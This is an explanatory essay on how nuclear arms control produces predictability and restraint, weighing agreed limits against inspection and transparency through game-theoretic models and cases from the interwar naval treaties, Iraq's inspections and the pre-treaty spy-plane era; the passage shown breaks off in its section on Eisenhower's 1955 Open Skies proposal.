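# How arms control creates predictability and restraint, and what information and verification contribute

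## What arms control is meant to achieve

Arms control is restraint or military cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. They may write it into a treaty, or one side may reciprocate the other's actions. According to the textbook *Arms Control at a Crossroads* (Larsen and Smith, 2024), such an arrangement can regulate the location, number, readiness and type of forces. The best-known examples concern long-range nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) counts eight formal agreements on these weapons between Washington and Moscow, beginning in 1972. The last, New START, expired in February 2026 with no successor ready.

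Disarmament is an older and more demanding idea than arms control. It means getting rid of a whole class of weapons, or all of them, and victors have often forced it on the defeated. In the 1950s American and Soviet diplomats argued over "general and complete disarmament" without reaching agreement. Gallagher, in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, partly blames Washington's insistence that inspection must prove itself before any control took effect. Around 1960 a group of scholars, many of them in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried something more modest. They assumed that both superpowers would keep nuclear weapons and asked which arrangements would make the weapons less dangerous. Schelling (2005), in an essay that the journal *Dædalus* first printed in 1960, described military collaboration with potential enemies as "a vast new area to be explored" once people stopped thinking only of disarmament.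 Such collaboration might leave the number of weapons unchanged, or even favour building more of a safer kind. Arms control and disarmament still sometimes overlap, as in the INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles.

### The aims of 1961

*Strategy and Arms Control*, which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin published in 1961, set the field's agenda. They wanted arms control to make a war that neither side wants less likely, to limit the scope and violence of war if it came, and to cut the cost of preparing for it. Michael Krepon, in a note for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute he co-founded, calls these aims canonical but shows how little other strategists agreed about them. The futurist Herman Kahn accepted all three but ranked saving money lower. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, wrote in 1976 that saving money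 was the most sensible aim. He thought superpower war was already extremely improbable, doubted that arms control could make it much less likely, and believed that only very small arsenals would make a nuclear war less destructive. He liked the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 because it saved taxpayers from paying for an expensive and technically poor missile defence.

Schelling and Halperin worried about what weapons would tempt a government to do in a crisis, and they did not think that reducing the number of weapons was the main way to achieve the aims of arms control. Nelson (2018) notes in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* that, in a later edition of their book, they complained that negotiators were preoccupied with across-the-board numerical limits when banning particular systems might do more to prevent war.

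Hedley Bull, an Australian working in London, published *The Control of the Arms Race* in the same year. He defined arms control as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy" (quoted in Krepon 2012, *Hedley Bull*), and applied this to the level, character, deployment and use of armaments. His definition is narrower than Schelling's phrase. A telephone line between two capitals is plainly military collaboration between enemies, as Schelling's phrase requires, but it would be hard to call it arms control on Bull's wording because it restrains nobody's armaments policy. Bull's larger aims were more ambitious than Schelling's. As Gallagher reads him, he wanted arms control to strengthen order among sovereign states, and he expected rules to last only if the states under them thought them fair.

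In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out that preventing wars through arms control requires some idea of what causes them. John Maurer (2018) builds on this point in *The Purposes of Arms Control* and identifies three purposes, each based on a different theory of war. People who blame arms manufacturers, armed services and the culture around them want disarmament, because it would break the hold of those groups. People who blame certain weapons, especially those that reward striking first, want stability and would ban only the dangerous types. People who blame aggressive states want advantage, through terms that bind the dangerous state more tightly than the peaceful one, as when Britain and the United States held Japan to six tons of warship for every ten of their own.

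Each purpose has its critics. Disarmament may remove the forces that deter an attack. It is often unclear whether a given weapon is stabilizing. A state that seeks advantage has to persuade its rival to accept worse terms. Maurer finds the historical record ambiguous on both disarmament and stability, and observes that governments have seldom chosen just one purpose. American officials, for example, supported the ABM Treaty for all three reasons. People can therefore agree on every fact about a treaty and still disagree about whether it worked.

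### How an agreement could do this

Most of the benefits hoped for from arms control depend on predictability, the ability to forecast a rival's forces and actions well enough to plan without assuming the worst. Suppose a military planner believes a rival state will have between 200 and 1,000 missiles in ten years. Preparing for too few could lose her country a war, while preparing for too many would only waste money, so she plans for 1,000. The rival's planner sees the resulting forces, has the same doubts about her country, and does the same. If both states accept a cap of 400 and trust each other to keep it, each can plan for 400 missiles and stop preparing for another 600. The cap has this effect even if neither state ever meant to build more than 400.

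It matters whether a military planner trusts a cap on her rival's missiles. If the cap is 400 but she thinks the rival could hide another 150, she will plan against 550. Without a cap, she must plan for what the rival could build, even if inspectors can count its current missiles. If they count 300 today, the rival can build 100 a year, and her own country needs four years to respond, she must plan against 700. (These figures are invented.) Which total is smaller depends on how easily missiles can be hidden and how fast they can be built, so arithmetic alone does not show whether limits or information help more. The speed of a build-up also matters under a cap, because a state might leave or break the limit fast enough to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. Negotiators call this breakout, and Knox explains that New START capped spare launchers as well as deployed ones to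 make it harder.

Real planners describe their work in much the same way. General Kevin Chilton, who then commanded American nuclear forces, told the Senate in July 2010 that without New START's verification regime his staff would have to "use worst-case analyses" in deciding what forces the country needed (Chilton 2010). They would also have to divert scarce intelligence assets to watching Russia. He was arguing for ratification, however, and did not estimate how many extra weapons the worst case would have required. Knox gives firmer evidence that planners use such caps, reporting that both countries built their later modernization programmes around the treaty's limits.

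Nelson argues that officials usually cannot weigh each possibility by its likelihood because they do not know the likelihoods. She distinguishes risk, where the outcome is unknown but its probability is known, from uncertainty, where the probability is unknown too. Under uncertainty people rely on rules of thumb, and officials who deal with nuclear weapons tend to assume the most terrible case they can imagine. This habit does not always lead to more weapons, and Nelson thinks it led President Eisenhower to favour cutting the American arsenal whatever Moscow did.

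Restraint is a separate benefit. A state shows restraint when it refrains from building, deploying or doing something that it could have and otherwise would have. A cap of 400 does not restrain a state that wanted only 300, though it can still improve the other side's forecast. Chilton came close to admitting that New START might not restrain Russia when he said that the treaty would hold Russia to its limits whether or not Russia would have stayed within them anyway. Real restraint usually depends on an exchange in which each side gives up a weapon it wants because the other does too, and each would resume if the other did. Larsen and Smith acknowledge that this is an odd way to seek safety, because a state accepts lower forces than a strict reading of the threat would suggest and makes its security depend in part on an adversary's cooperation.

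Arms control is also meant to reduce the risk of miscalculation, which is a decision to arm, escalate or attack based on a wrong belief about a rival's forces or intentions. The scholars of 1960 worried most about what Schelling called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Jervis describes how this fear could start a war between two governments that both prefer peace. If their weapons favour whoever fires first, each government gets ready to fire because it suspects the other may be about to. These preparations make both more suspicious, until firing first looks safer than waiting.

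A small calculation shows how an agreement might make a first strike less likely. Suppose a state loses 60 in a war if it strikes first, 100 if its rival does, and nothing if there is peace. If *p* is the probability that the rival is about to attack, waiting has an expected loss of 100*p*, so striking first looks better once *p* exceeds 0.6. Now suppose a treaty replaces missiles in vulnerable silos with missiles on submarines, which an attacker cannot find. A first strike no longer prevents retaliation, so the loss from striking first rises to perhaps 95, and *p* would have to exceed 0.95. Advance notice of military exercises does not change these losses, but it can keep *p* low because troops on the move no longer look like the beginning of an attack. Limits on weapons therefore mainly reduce the advantage of striking first, while information mainly reduces the fear that the rival will.

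Neither is a complete remedy. Jervis notes that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet officer on the island shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. Washington would not have predicted this even with perfect knowledge of Moscow's intentions, and the incident convinced President Kennedy that the crisis had become too dangerous to continue.

### Limits, information or neither

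To judge what produces predictability and restraint, one has to distinguish a few terms. A limit is an agreed rule on what a state may build, test, deploy or do. Verification is gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping to a limit, so it requires a limit. A transparency measure is an agreed exchange of information, such as a notification or an observer visit, and can exist without any limit. Unilateral monitoring is watching a rival without its help, by satellite, interception or spies. In treaties, a state's own remote monitoring, chiefly by satellite, is called its national technical means. Cooperative monitoring, such as on-site inspections and data exchanges, requires the other side's consent.

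Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, is among those who credit agreed limits with making an opponent more predictable. She told the Senate Armed Services Committee that this predictability steadies deterrence and keeps a government from spending more than it must (Gottemoeller 2026). She values inspections, data exchanges and notifications as additions to national technical means for checking compliance. Her best evidence is that Russia kept its forces to the treaty's numbers after it stopped carrying out the verification provisions in February 2023, and that the United States could confirm this from a distance. In her words, "some essential predictability has remained". This shows that limits can survive for a time without cooperative monitoring, but not that they can work without information, because American satellites continued to supply it.

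On this view, verification only has to be good enough, but scholars and officials have disagreed about how good that is. Gallagher reports that the Cambridge scholars asked for "adequate" verification, able to detect a militarily important violation in time to prevent damage to national security. Officials under President Reagan demanded a stricter standard, which they called "effective" verification, because they believed that even small-scale cheating could bring Moscow a military or political gain.

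Others put information first. Nelson writes that people once judged agreements almost exclusively by the limits they imposed and the stability they provided, but now increasingly judge them by the transparency they provide. She thinks negotiators favor ceilings on weapons because ceilings are easy to count and agree on, but that the resulting treaties work less well as technology and politics change. She prefers broad agreements with a steady supply of information and terms the parties can adjust, though she does not propose abolishing limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) made a narrower case for inspection while New START was still in full operation, arguing that the treaty gave American intelligence agencies information they were unlikely to get any other way. Some have gone further and claimed that states can do without limits altogether. In the 1990s, according to Gallagher, many former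 champions of treaties decided that voluntary transparency and joint projects to secure weapons would reduce the danger faster, and some Americans later hoped that openness would make formal arms control unnecessary. Michael Albertson's 2026 proposal for arms control after New START belongs to this line of thought.

Gallagher herself is doubtful, citing the Obama administration's attempt to calm Russian fears of American missile defence by being open about its plans. Russian officials accepted that the effort was sincere but still asked for firm guarantees about what the system might become. They could learn about present plans from what the administration disclosed, but those disclosures did not bind a later president. A government may also fear that whatever it reveals will help an attacker, a difficulty known as the transparency–security trade-off.

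David Trachtenberg, a former American defence official, thinks both camps start from a mistake. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), he argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order, while Russia and China want to replace it and are building up their forces to do so. In his view, states with opposed aims will not accept any limit that matters, and will cheat if they sign one. He also thinks more transparency will not reconcile Russia and China to an order they dislike. He is willing to hold talks with them as long as the talks do not become negotiations.

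Trachtenberg's argument is strongest against the hope that treaties will mend relations between rivals. It does not show that opposed aims rule out meaningful agreement, because two governments can want incompatible world orders and still both want to avoid an unintended nuclear war. Jervis made this point about the Soviet Union, arguing that even a highly aggressive adversary can stumble into a war it does not want and so has a reason to cooperate. He added that the enemies in the Second World War refrained throughout from using poison gas, although their aims were almost completely opposed. Russia's conduct after 2023 also counts against Trachtenberg's claim. According to Knox, the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia undertook no large-scale activity above New START's limits, even during the war in Ukraine.

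### The selection problem

Trachtenberg also repeats the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. Britain and the United States, for example, could easily sign a treaty but don't need one. This makes the effects of treaties hard to judge, because states sign them when relations already allow it. If calm follows, the treaty may have caused it, or whatever made the treaty possible may have caused both. Bull had already argued in 1961, in passages that Krepon quotes, that arms races arise from political conflicts and subside with them, and that no system of arms control will start or last unless certain political conditions hold. The series of agreements at the end of the Cold War is the obvious example. Jervis, writing at the time, thought that changes inside the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev had done more to bring them about than the ingenuity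 of arms controllers.

Selection also affects what treaties contain, because governments prefer to sign limits that require them to give up little. Gallagher notes that New START's ceilings fitted the previous administration's nuclear plans, and that the one strategic arms agreement George W. Bush signed with Russia committed the United States to reductions it had already chosen to make. Even perfect compliance with such limits is therefore weak evidence of restraint.

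Critics of arms control, like its advocates, have difficulty showing what a treaty caused. Trachtenberg criticizes the ABM Treaty because the Soviet Union's greatest build-up of large missiles for attacking American forces came after 1972. But governments seek agreements with the rivals they fear, who are also the most likely to be arming. Without the treaty, the build-up might have been larger or the same, and the sequence of events does not establish which.

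Comparing years with treaties to years without them is therefore of little help. A better approach is to look for cases that had limits without cooperative monitoring, or cooperative monitoring without limits, ideally between the same two rivals so that much else stays the same. Satellite photography does not count as cooperative monitoring, since nobody has to consent to it. The main cases follow.

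| Case | Limits | Cooperative monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Spy planes and satellites over missile forces, 1955–1969 | No | No |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes | No |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed 1974 | Yes | Only from the late 1980s |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | No inspections |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | No |
| American and Soviet nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Yes, by reciprocal promise | No |
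| Hotlines, notifications and observers | No | Partly: messages, notices and visits |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes |
| New START, 2011–2023 | Yes | Yes, though inspections stopped in 2020 |
| New START, 2023–2026 | Yes | No |

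## When restraint needs more than information

Information alone can bring about restraint if a government would hold back once it was certain that its rival would. Some governments would, and they need only reassurance. Others would use the chance to get ahead, and knowing more about the rival gives them no reason not to. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, models the first case as a stag hunt and the second as a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters who all stay at their posts eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) applied both games to states deciding whether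 to arm.

The invented numbers below show how much a state values each outcome. Its rival values its own outcomes in the same way.

| Outcome | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 3 |
| The state arms, its rival restrains | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 1 |
| The state restrains, its rival arms | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a state in the stag hunt believes its rival will restrain itself with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, while arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so restraint is at least as good once *p* reaches 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to restrain itself will therefore arm, even though it would prefer that neither state did. If inspectors raise its estimate to 70 percent, it will stop. The two states then don't need a limit on arms, and neither has given up anything it wanted.

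Talk may be less effective than inspection. A state that had already decided to arm would still want its rival to show restraint, since its payoff would then be 3 rather than 2, so its own promises of restraint are weak evidence of what it will do. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, is more hopeful about talk and finds it far-fetched that two governments would miss the better outcome if coordination were their only problem. Jervis thinks they might well miss it, because one government may doubt that the other understands the situation or can control its impulses, and voicing the doubt makes matters worse. He believes inspection can help by calming immediate worries and giving warning of later dangers, though even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a peaceful rival will stay peaceful.

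In the prisoner's dilemma, arming gives a state a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival arms. Arming is better by 1 in both cases, so a state's estimate of *p* doesn't affect its choice. Both states therefore arm even with perfect information about each other.

Officials have reasoned in roughly this way. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to extend a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built, but would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would.

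Restraint becomes possible in the prisoner's dilemma if the states play it repeatedly and can respond to cheating. Let them choose every year, and let each value next year's results at 0.9 of this year's. They agree on what counts as arming, and once either catches the other at it, both arm for good. A state that always complies gets 3 a year, which is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 in total. If it cheats for one year it gets 4. With probability *q* its rival finds out, and the future is then worth only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Otherwise the state can go back to complying, with a future worth 30. Cheating is therefore worth

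4 + 0.9[10*q* + 30(1 − *q*)] = 31 − 18*q*,

which is no better than 30 as long as *q* is at least 1/18.

A detection rate as low as one in eighteen is enough because a year of cheating gains only 1, while getting caught loses the state 20 in future value. A less patient state needs much closer watching. If it values next year only half as much as this year, the required detection rate rises to one half.

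Monitoring deters cheating in this game only because the rival responds to the violations it detects. If the rival saw every violation and did nothing, a state could arm every year and collect 40. The rival also has to know what counts as a violation. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, treats the ability to tell cooperation from defection as one condition for reciprocity, and an agreed limit helps states do so by marking where permitted behaviour ends. Jervis adds that states can break a large exchange into small steps, so that nobody gains much from a single betrayal.

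### The price of letting inspectors in

Rivals seldom limit their arms, which is puzzling if a modest chance of detection is enough and a state can raise that chance by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the obstacle is usually the transparency–security trade-off. An inspector who comes to confirm that a base has no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. In a 1951 estimate that they quote, the Central Intelligence Agency warned that the more thorough the inspection, the less Moscow could hide, but also "the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US".

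Their model has an arming state, which might arm, and a monitoring state, which wants to stop it. In each round the two divide something worth 1, such as influence over disputed territory. Each values the next round at δ times the present one, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − δ). In every round the monitoring state either offers a division or takes a costly action that ends the game. That action might be an invasion, sanctions, a covert attempt to overthrow the other government, or an arms build-up of its own. The arming state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. If it accepts, it may secretly invest in arms at a cost of *k*, and the investment succeeds with probability λ.

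A successful attempt to arm becomes public at once, because the newly armed state wants its rival to know what it can now demand. The rival detects a failed attempt with probability τ. If the arming state is closed, τ depends only on the rival's unilateral monitoring. Openness raises τ, but may also improve the rival's prospects in a conflict and worsen those of the arming state.

Coe and Vaynman's first proposition describes what happens without a deal. The arming state stays closed and invests in arms, and the monitoring state either tolerates this or resorts to conflict. The arming state stays closed so that its rival will not learn how to fight it more effectively. It does not need to hide the fact that it is arming, as Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix, because both sides expect it to arm.

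The second proposition concerns a closed deal, in which the monitoring state relies on its own intelligence and pays for restraint with a more generous division. Let *S* be the surplus that the two save by having a deal, which is 1/(1 − δ) minus what both would receive if it collapsed. Let *W* be the value of conflict to the arming state once it has its new weapons, and *V* what it would receive if the deal collapsed before then. A closed deal is possible if, and only if,

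δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gain from success, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the surplus at stake times the chance that cheating will end the deal, either because it succeeds openly or because it fails and is discovered.

Some invented figures show how demanding this is. Let δ be 0.9, so that there is 10 to divide, and let both λ and *k* be 0.1. An immediate conflict is worth 6.6 to the monitoring state and 3 to the arming state. Once the arming state has its weapons, conflict is worth 3.5 and 6. Without a deal the states would fight, because together they would insist on 9.6, and peace while one of them arms is worth only 9.47 after subtracting the roughly 0.53 that the arming state can expect to spend on its efforts. A deal therefore saves 10 − 9.6 = 0.4. The temptation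 to cheat is 0.9 × 0.1 × (6 − 3) − 0.1 = 0.17, and the penalty is 0.36(0.1 + 0.9τ). For the penalty to be large enough, τ must be at least about 0.41, which means the monitoring state's own intelligence must catch at least that share of attempts in each round.

A smaller temptation would lower this figure. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a technically advanced state that agrees to keep no more than a hundred nuclear weapons needs less watching than one that agrees to keep none, because a few hidden warheads would matter much less.

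Suppose now that satellites and spies catch only 10 percent of attempts. The two states need an open deal, in which the arming state admits inspectors. According to the third proposition, the inequality above must still hold, with the higher detection rate that openness brings and with *V* and *S* adjusted for a monitoring state that can punish cheating by attacking while the other is still open. There is also a second requirement. Let *M* be the value of conflict to the monitoring state while its rival is open, and *V*₀ what the arming state would receive without a deal if it were closed, which is 3 here. Then

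1 + δ*M* − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*V*₀] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

This covers the ways each state might openly leave the deal. The monitoring state could use what its inspectors learned to attack in the next round, which is worth δ*M*. The arming state could expel the inspectors and start to arm, which is worth −*k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*V*₀]. The 1 is the present round's benefit, which the two states share in any case. If these three terms add up to more than the total available, no division will keep both states in the deal.

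Whether a deal is possible now depends on how much inspections reveal. Suppose that each unit added to τ moves 0.5 of conflict value from the arming state to the monitoring state, so that raising detection from 0.1 to 0.5 moves 0.2. To deter secret cheating, 0.36(0.1 + 0.9τ) must be at least 0.17 + 0.045(τ − 0.1), which requires τ to be at least about 0.46. To keep both sides from walking out, 9.81 + 0.45(τ − 0.1) must not exceed 10, which limits τ to about 0.52. A deal is therefore possible only in this narrow range, and if inspections were twice as revealing, no value of τ would meet both conditions.

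| Conflict value that moves per unit of added detection | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe to allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes, within narrow bounds |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.31 | No |

The minimum rises with the danger because the arming state then gains less from complying and loses less from punishment, while it still gains as much from new weapons.

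Coe and Vaynman conclude from cases like the top row that rivals could always find a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspection revealed nothing of military use. But they assume that rounds are short, so that a single round of cheating seldom succeeds. If λ is 0.3 instead of 0.1 in this example, even certain detection cannot support a deal, because the arming state has nearly a one-in-three chance of finishing before its rival can react.

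The trade-off is milder when what inspectors need to see is far from other secrets. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and often civilian, whereas a state could design a bomb's explosive parts at any of its military bases and pass off the tests as ordinary ones. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of nuclear plants but no monitoring of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would in principle remove the trade-off, if both states trusted it and neither could infiltrate it.

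### Battleships and aircraft between the wars

Coe and Vaynman look for the trade-off in the interwar disarmament conferences, the Cold War and the dispute over Iraq's weapons. They calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. In the Cold War case, they argue that satellites made SALT I possible after a similar American proposal for a freeze failed in 1964, and that less revealing inspections made the INF Treaty possible.

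Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large warships. Neither treaty provided for inspection, but a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers reported on its progress. American officials considered such ships "easy to count and difficult to hide". The British Admiralty admitted that spies might miss a small excess of tonnage but was confident that they would notice one large enough to matter. This met the standard of adequate verification that the Cambridge scholars called for some thirty years later.

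The naval limits suppressed competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, although the powers kept arming in other ways. Political changes in Japan and Germany then ended the limits. Foreign spies could still count battleships as well as before, but the Japanese government no longer wanted the limits.

Aircraft and soldiers were much harder to count. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly from trained civilians. Inspection could have dealt with this. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament closely after 1919, and both British and French officials believed that the system had worked. France insisted on inspection in any general agreement on land or air forces. Britain refused, and Coe and Vaynman found the reason in its cabinet papers. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks of war material had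 fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. American officials feared that inspectors would show Japan how poorly the United States had defended the Philippines.

The papers show clearly that fear of exposure made these governments oppose inspection, but they fit the model less exactly than Coe and Vaynman suggest. In the model, a state refuses inspection because its rival would exploit what the inspectors saw. The British cabinet worried at least as much about France, which Britain had promised to defend against Germany under the Locarno treaty of 1925. If French inspectors saw how little Britain had in store, the promise would lose its value. Inspection can evidently harm a state even when the inspectors come from a friendly country.

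Coe and Vaynman found little support in conference transcripts and internal papers for another possible explanation, that governments limited battleships because they thought them offensive weapons. Each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive, and the conferences never agreed on a definition. Coe and Vaynman also note that the powers could have avoided the inspection problem by banning all mechanized vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked such a ban without having to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory, but it would have left the economy without lorries.

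### The inspection of Iraq, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports arms control, the resolution placed the burden of proof on Iraq. Iraq had to declare its programmes in full, inspectors would check the declarations, and the Council would decide whether to lift economic sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled nuclear matters, and a new body, UNSCOM, handled most of the rest. The Council also set up long-term monitoring with controls on trade. Inspectors left in 1998 and returned only in late 2002, a few months before the United States invaded.

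Investigators then found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it had meant to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq had thus been restrained for years but had remained unpredictable to Washington. Its restraint did not protect it, because it could not or would not supply evidence of that restraint.

Coe and Vaynman explain this by the danger that inspection posed to Saddam Hussein personally. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that was supposed to conceal the weapons programmes also protected him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like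 these, and in recordings of their meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Washington had few other means of finding out. Before 1991 Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme, and much of its biological programme stayed hidden until Saddam's son-in-law defected. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They had almost no direct evidence, but they did not expect any because Iraq was skilled at concealment. Senior officials took Iraq's obstruction as a further sign of guilt. Saddam may not have understood how this looked. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) reports that he knew the true state of his programmes and felt that the Americans must know it too.

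This is good evidence that the trade-off made Iraq resist inspection. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened, which is harder to believe. They cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country at modest cost after the invasion, as proof that thorough inspection was feasible, but the group had the support of an occupying army. They also have to assume that Washington would have left a disarmed Saddam in power. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003), published by a Middle East research group, attributed the crisis to the American policy of regime change, which President Bush and Congress both supported and which no other member of the Security Council had as official policy. If Washington wanted Saddam gone whether or not he disarmed, it could not credibly offer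 him anything for complying, and better inspection would not have changed this.

### When states cannot share what they know

Fearon's theory of war gives information a larger role. War is costly, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. If two states dispute $100, and each has an even chance of winning it all in a war that would cost each $20, then war is worth $30 to each. Both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30. But if both are certain they will win, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both.

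The two sides could avoid such a mistake by comparing what they know, so Fearon argues that ignorance alone cannot explain a war. Something must also keep governments from sharing their information, and he argues that it is their incentive to misrepresent it. A state that would give way has an incentive to claim that it would fight, so its rival learns nothing from the claim. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, and the German foreign secretary dismissed the prospect of such warnings as "blustering". Ten years earlier Russia had been confident of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and a sound plan, but it could not prove this to the Russians without giving the plan away, and they would not have taken its word.

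Coe and Vaynman leave this out. In their model, the states know everything about each other except whether the arming state is secretly investing. They also assume that monitoring never reveals anything that helps the inspected state, since a state with good news about its forces would already have published it. The Russo-Japanese case suggests otherwise. Publishing good news does not help if nobody believes it, and a visit by foreign officers might make it believable. Cooperative monitoring could then prevent a war without any limit on weapons, provided the visitors did not learn enough to ruin the advantage they had come to see.

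Fearon also describes wars that better information would not prevent, because neither state can trust the other to keep a bargain. He compares such states to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Each knows exactly what the other wants. Repeated encounters do not help, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate later. In the dispute over $100, suppose that whoever attacks first has an 80 percent chance of winning. Attacking is then worth $60 to each side, and no division of the $100 gives both sides that much. If an agreement on weapons cuts the attacker's chance to 60 percent, attacking is worth only $40, so neither side would gain by giving up an equal share of $50 to attack.

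Fearon doubts that leaders often face such a stark choice. Even in 1914, when leaders greatly overestimated the advantage of striking first, he does not find them reasoning that one side would always want to attack, whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of safe settlements, which makes other problems, including private information, harder to solve.

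### False alarms and domestic opposition

Coe and Vaynman's evidence on Iraq also exposes a weakness in their model, in which monitoring may miss a violation but never raises a false alarm. They say in a note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, though a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain. The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose an alarm goes off in 5 percent of years when nobody has cheated, and permanent retaliation follows. Even if both states always comply, the agreement will last twenty years on average, and complying is worth about 24 instead of 30. To deter cheating, the chance of an alarm when a state does cheat must now be about 0.13, more than double the previous 1/18. A milder response to the first alarm would preserve the agreement for longer, but would also reduce the penalty for cheating.

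In the model, both states also see the same signal and agree on what it means, but governments and experts could not agree even on what the inspectors in Iraq had accomplished. In the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, Daryl Kimball said that UNSCOM and the atomic energy agency had rid the country of most of its prohibited capabilities, even without its full cooperation. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* described the same years as a "charade" in which Baghdad had bargained away the inspectors' powers. Each had a point, since the inspectors had destroyed a great deal and Iraq had obstructed them. But a threat to respond to violations depends on somebody deciding that a violation has occurred, and the Security Council could not agree on whether to respond to Iraq with war or more inspections.

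Domestic politics is the other large omission. Coe and Vaynman treat each state as a single decision-maker and argue that domestic disputes mostly reflect the trade-off. If inspection were harmless, they say, a government could accept as much as its most sceptical faction demanded. Some of their own evidence suggests less straightforward motives. During the Cold War, American officials sometimes proposed inspections that they would have considered unsafe for their own country, because they expected Moscow to refuse, which would give them the moral high ground.

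Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that negotiations often run into difficulty before anyone discusses inspection. Leaders who do not fear a catastrophe see little reason to make concessions. A leader who seems eager for a deal invites the other side to demand more in return, perhaps in an unrelated dispute such as the war in Ukraine. Weisiger finds it hard to imagine an American president reaching an arms control agreement without a significant faction in Congress opposing it as not worth the concessions. Better monitoring might persuade members who worry about cheating, but those who object to the terms would still vote against the agreement.

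## Spy planes and satellites before any treaty, 1955 to 1969

From 1955 to 1969, no agreement limited the number of American or Soviet missiles, yet the United States learned more and more about the Soviet force. It monitored that force unilaterally after failing to get Moscow's consent. The period is therefore a fairly good test of what information can do without agreed limits on missiles.

### Open Skies and its substitutes

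At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. He said this would guard against a great surprise attack and would be "but a beginning" on the way to inspected disarmament. He admitted that nobody had found a way to confirm that a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons, so he offered information partly because he could not yet see how to verify limits. According to *Open Skies*, a later study of the proposal, he also had a tactical motive, which was to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament.

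Newspapers immediately disagreed about whether information alone could prevent war. TIME's *Ike’s Proposal* quoted Japan's *Mainichi Shimbun*, which argued that two states that could not keep secrets could not attack each other. Delhi's *Hindustan Standard* disagreed, writing that exchanging photographs "cannot have any practical bearing on peace or on war" until governments had agreed on disarmament.

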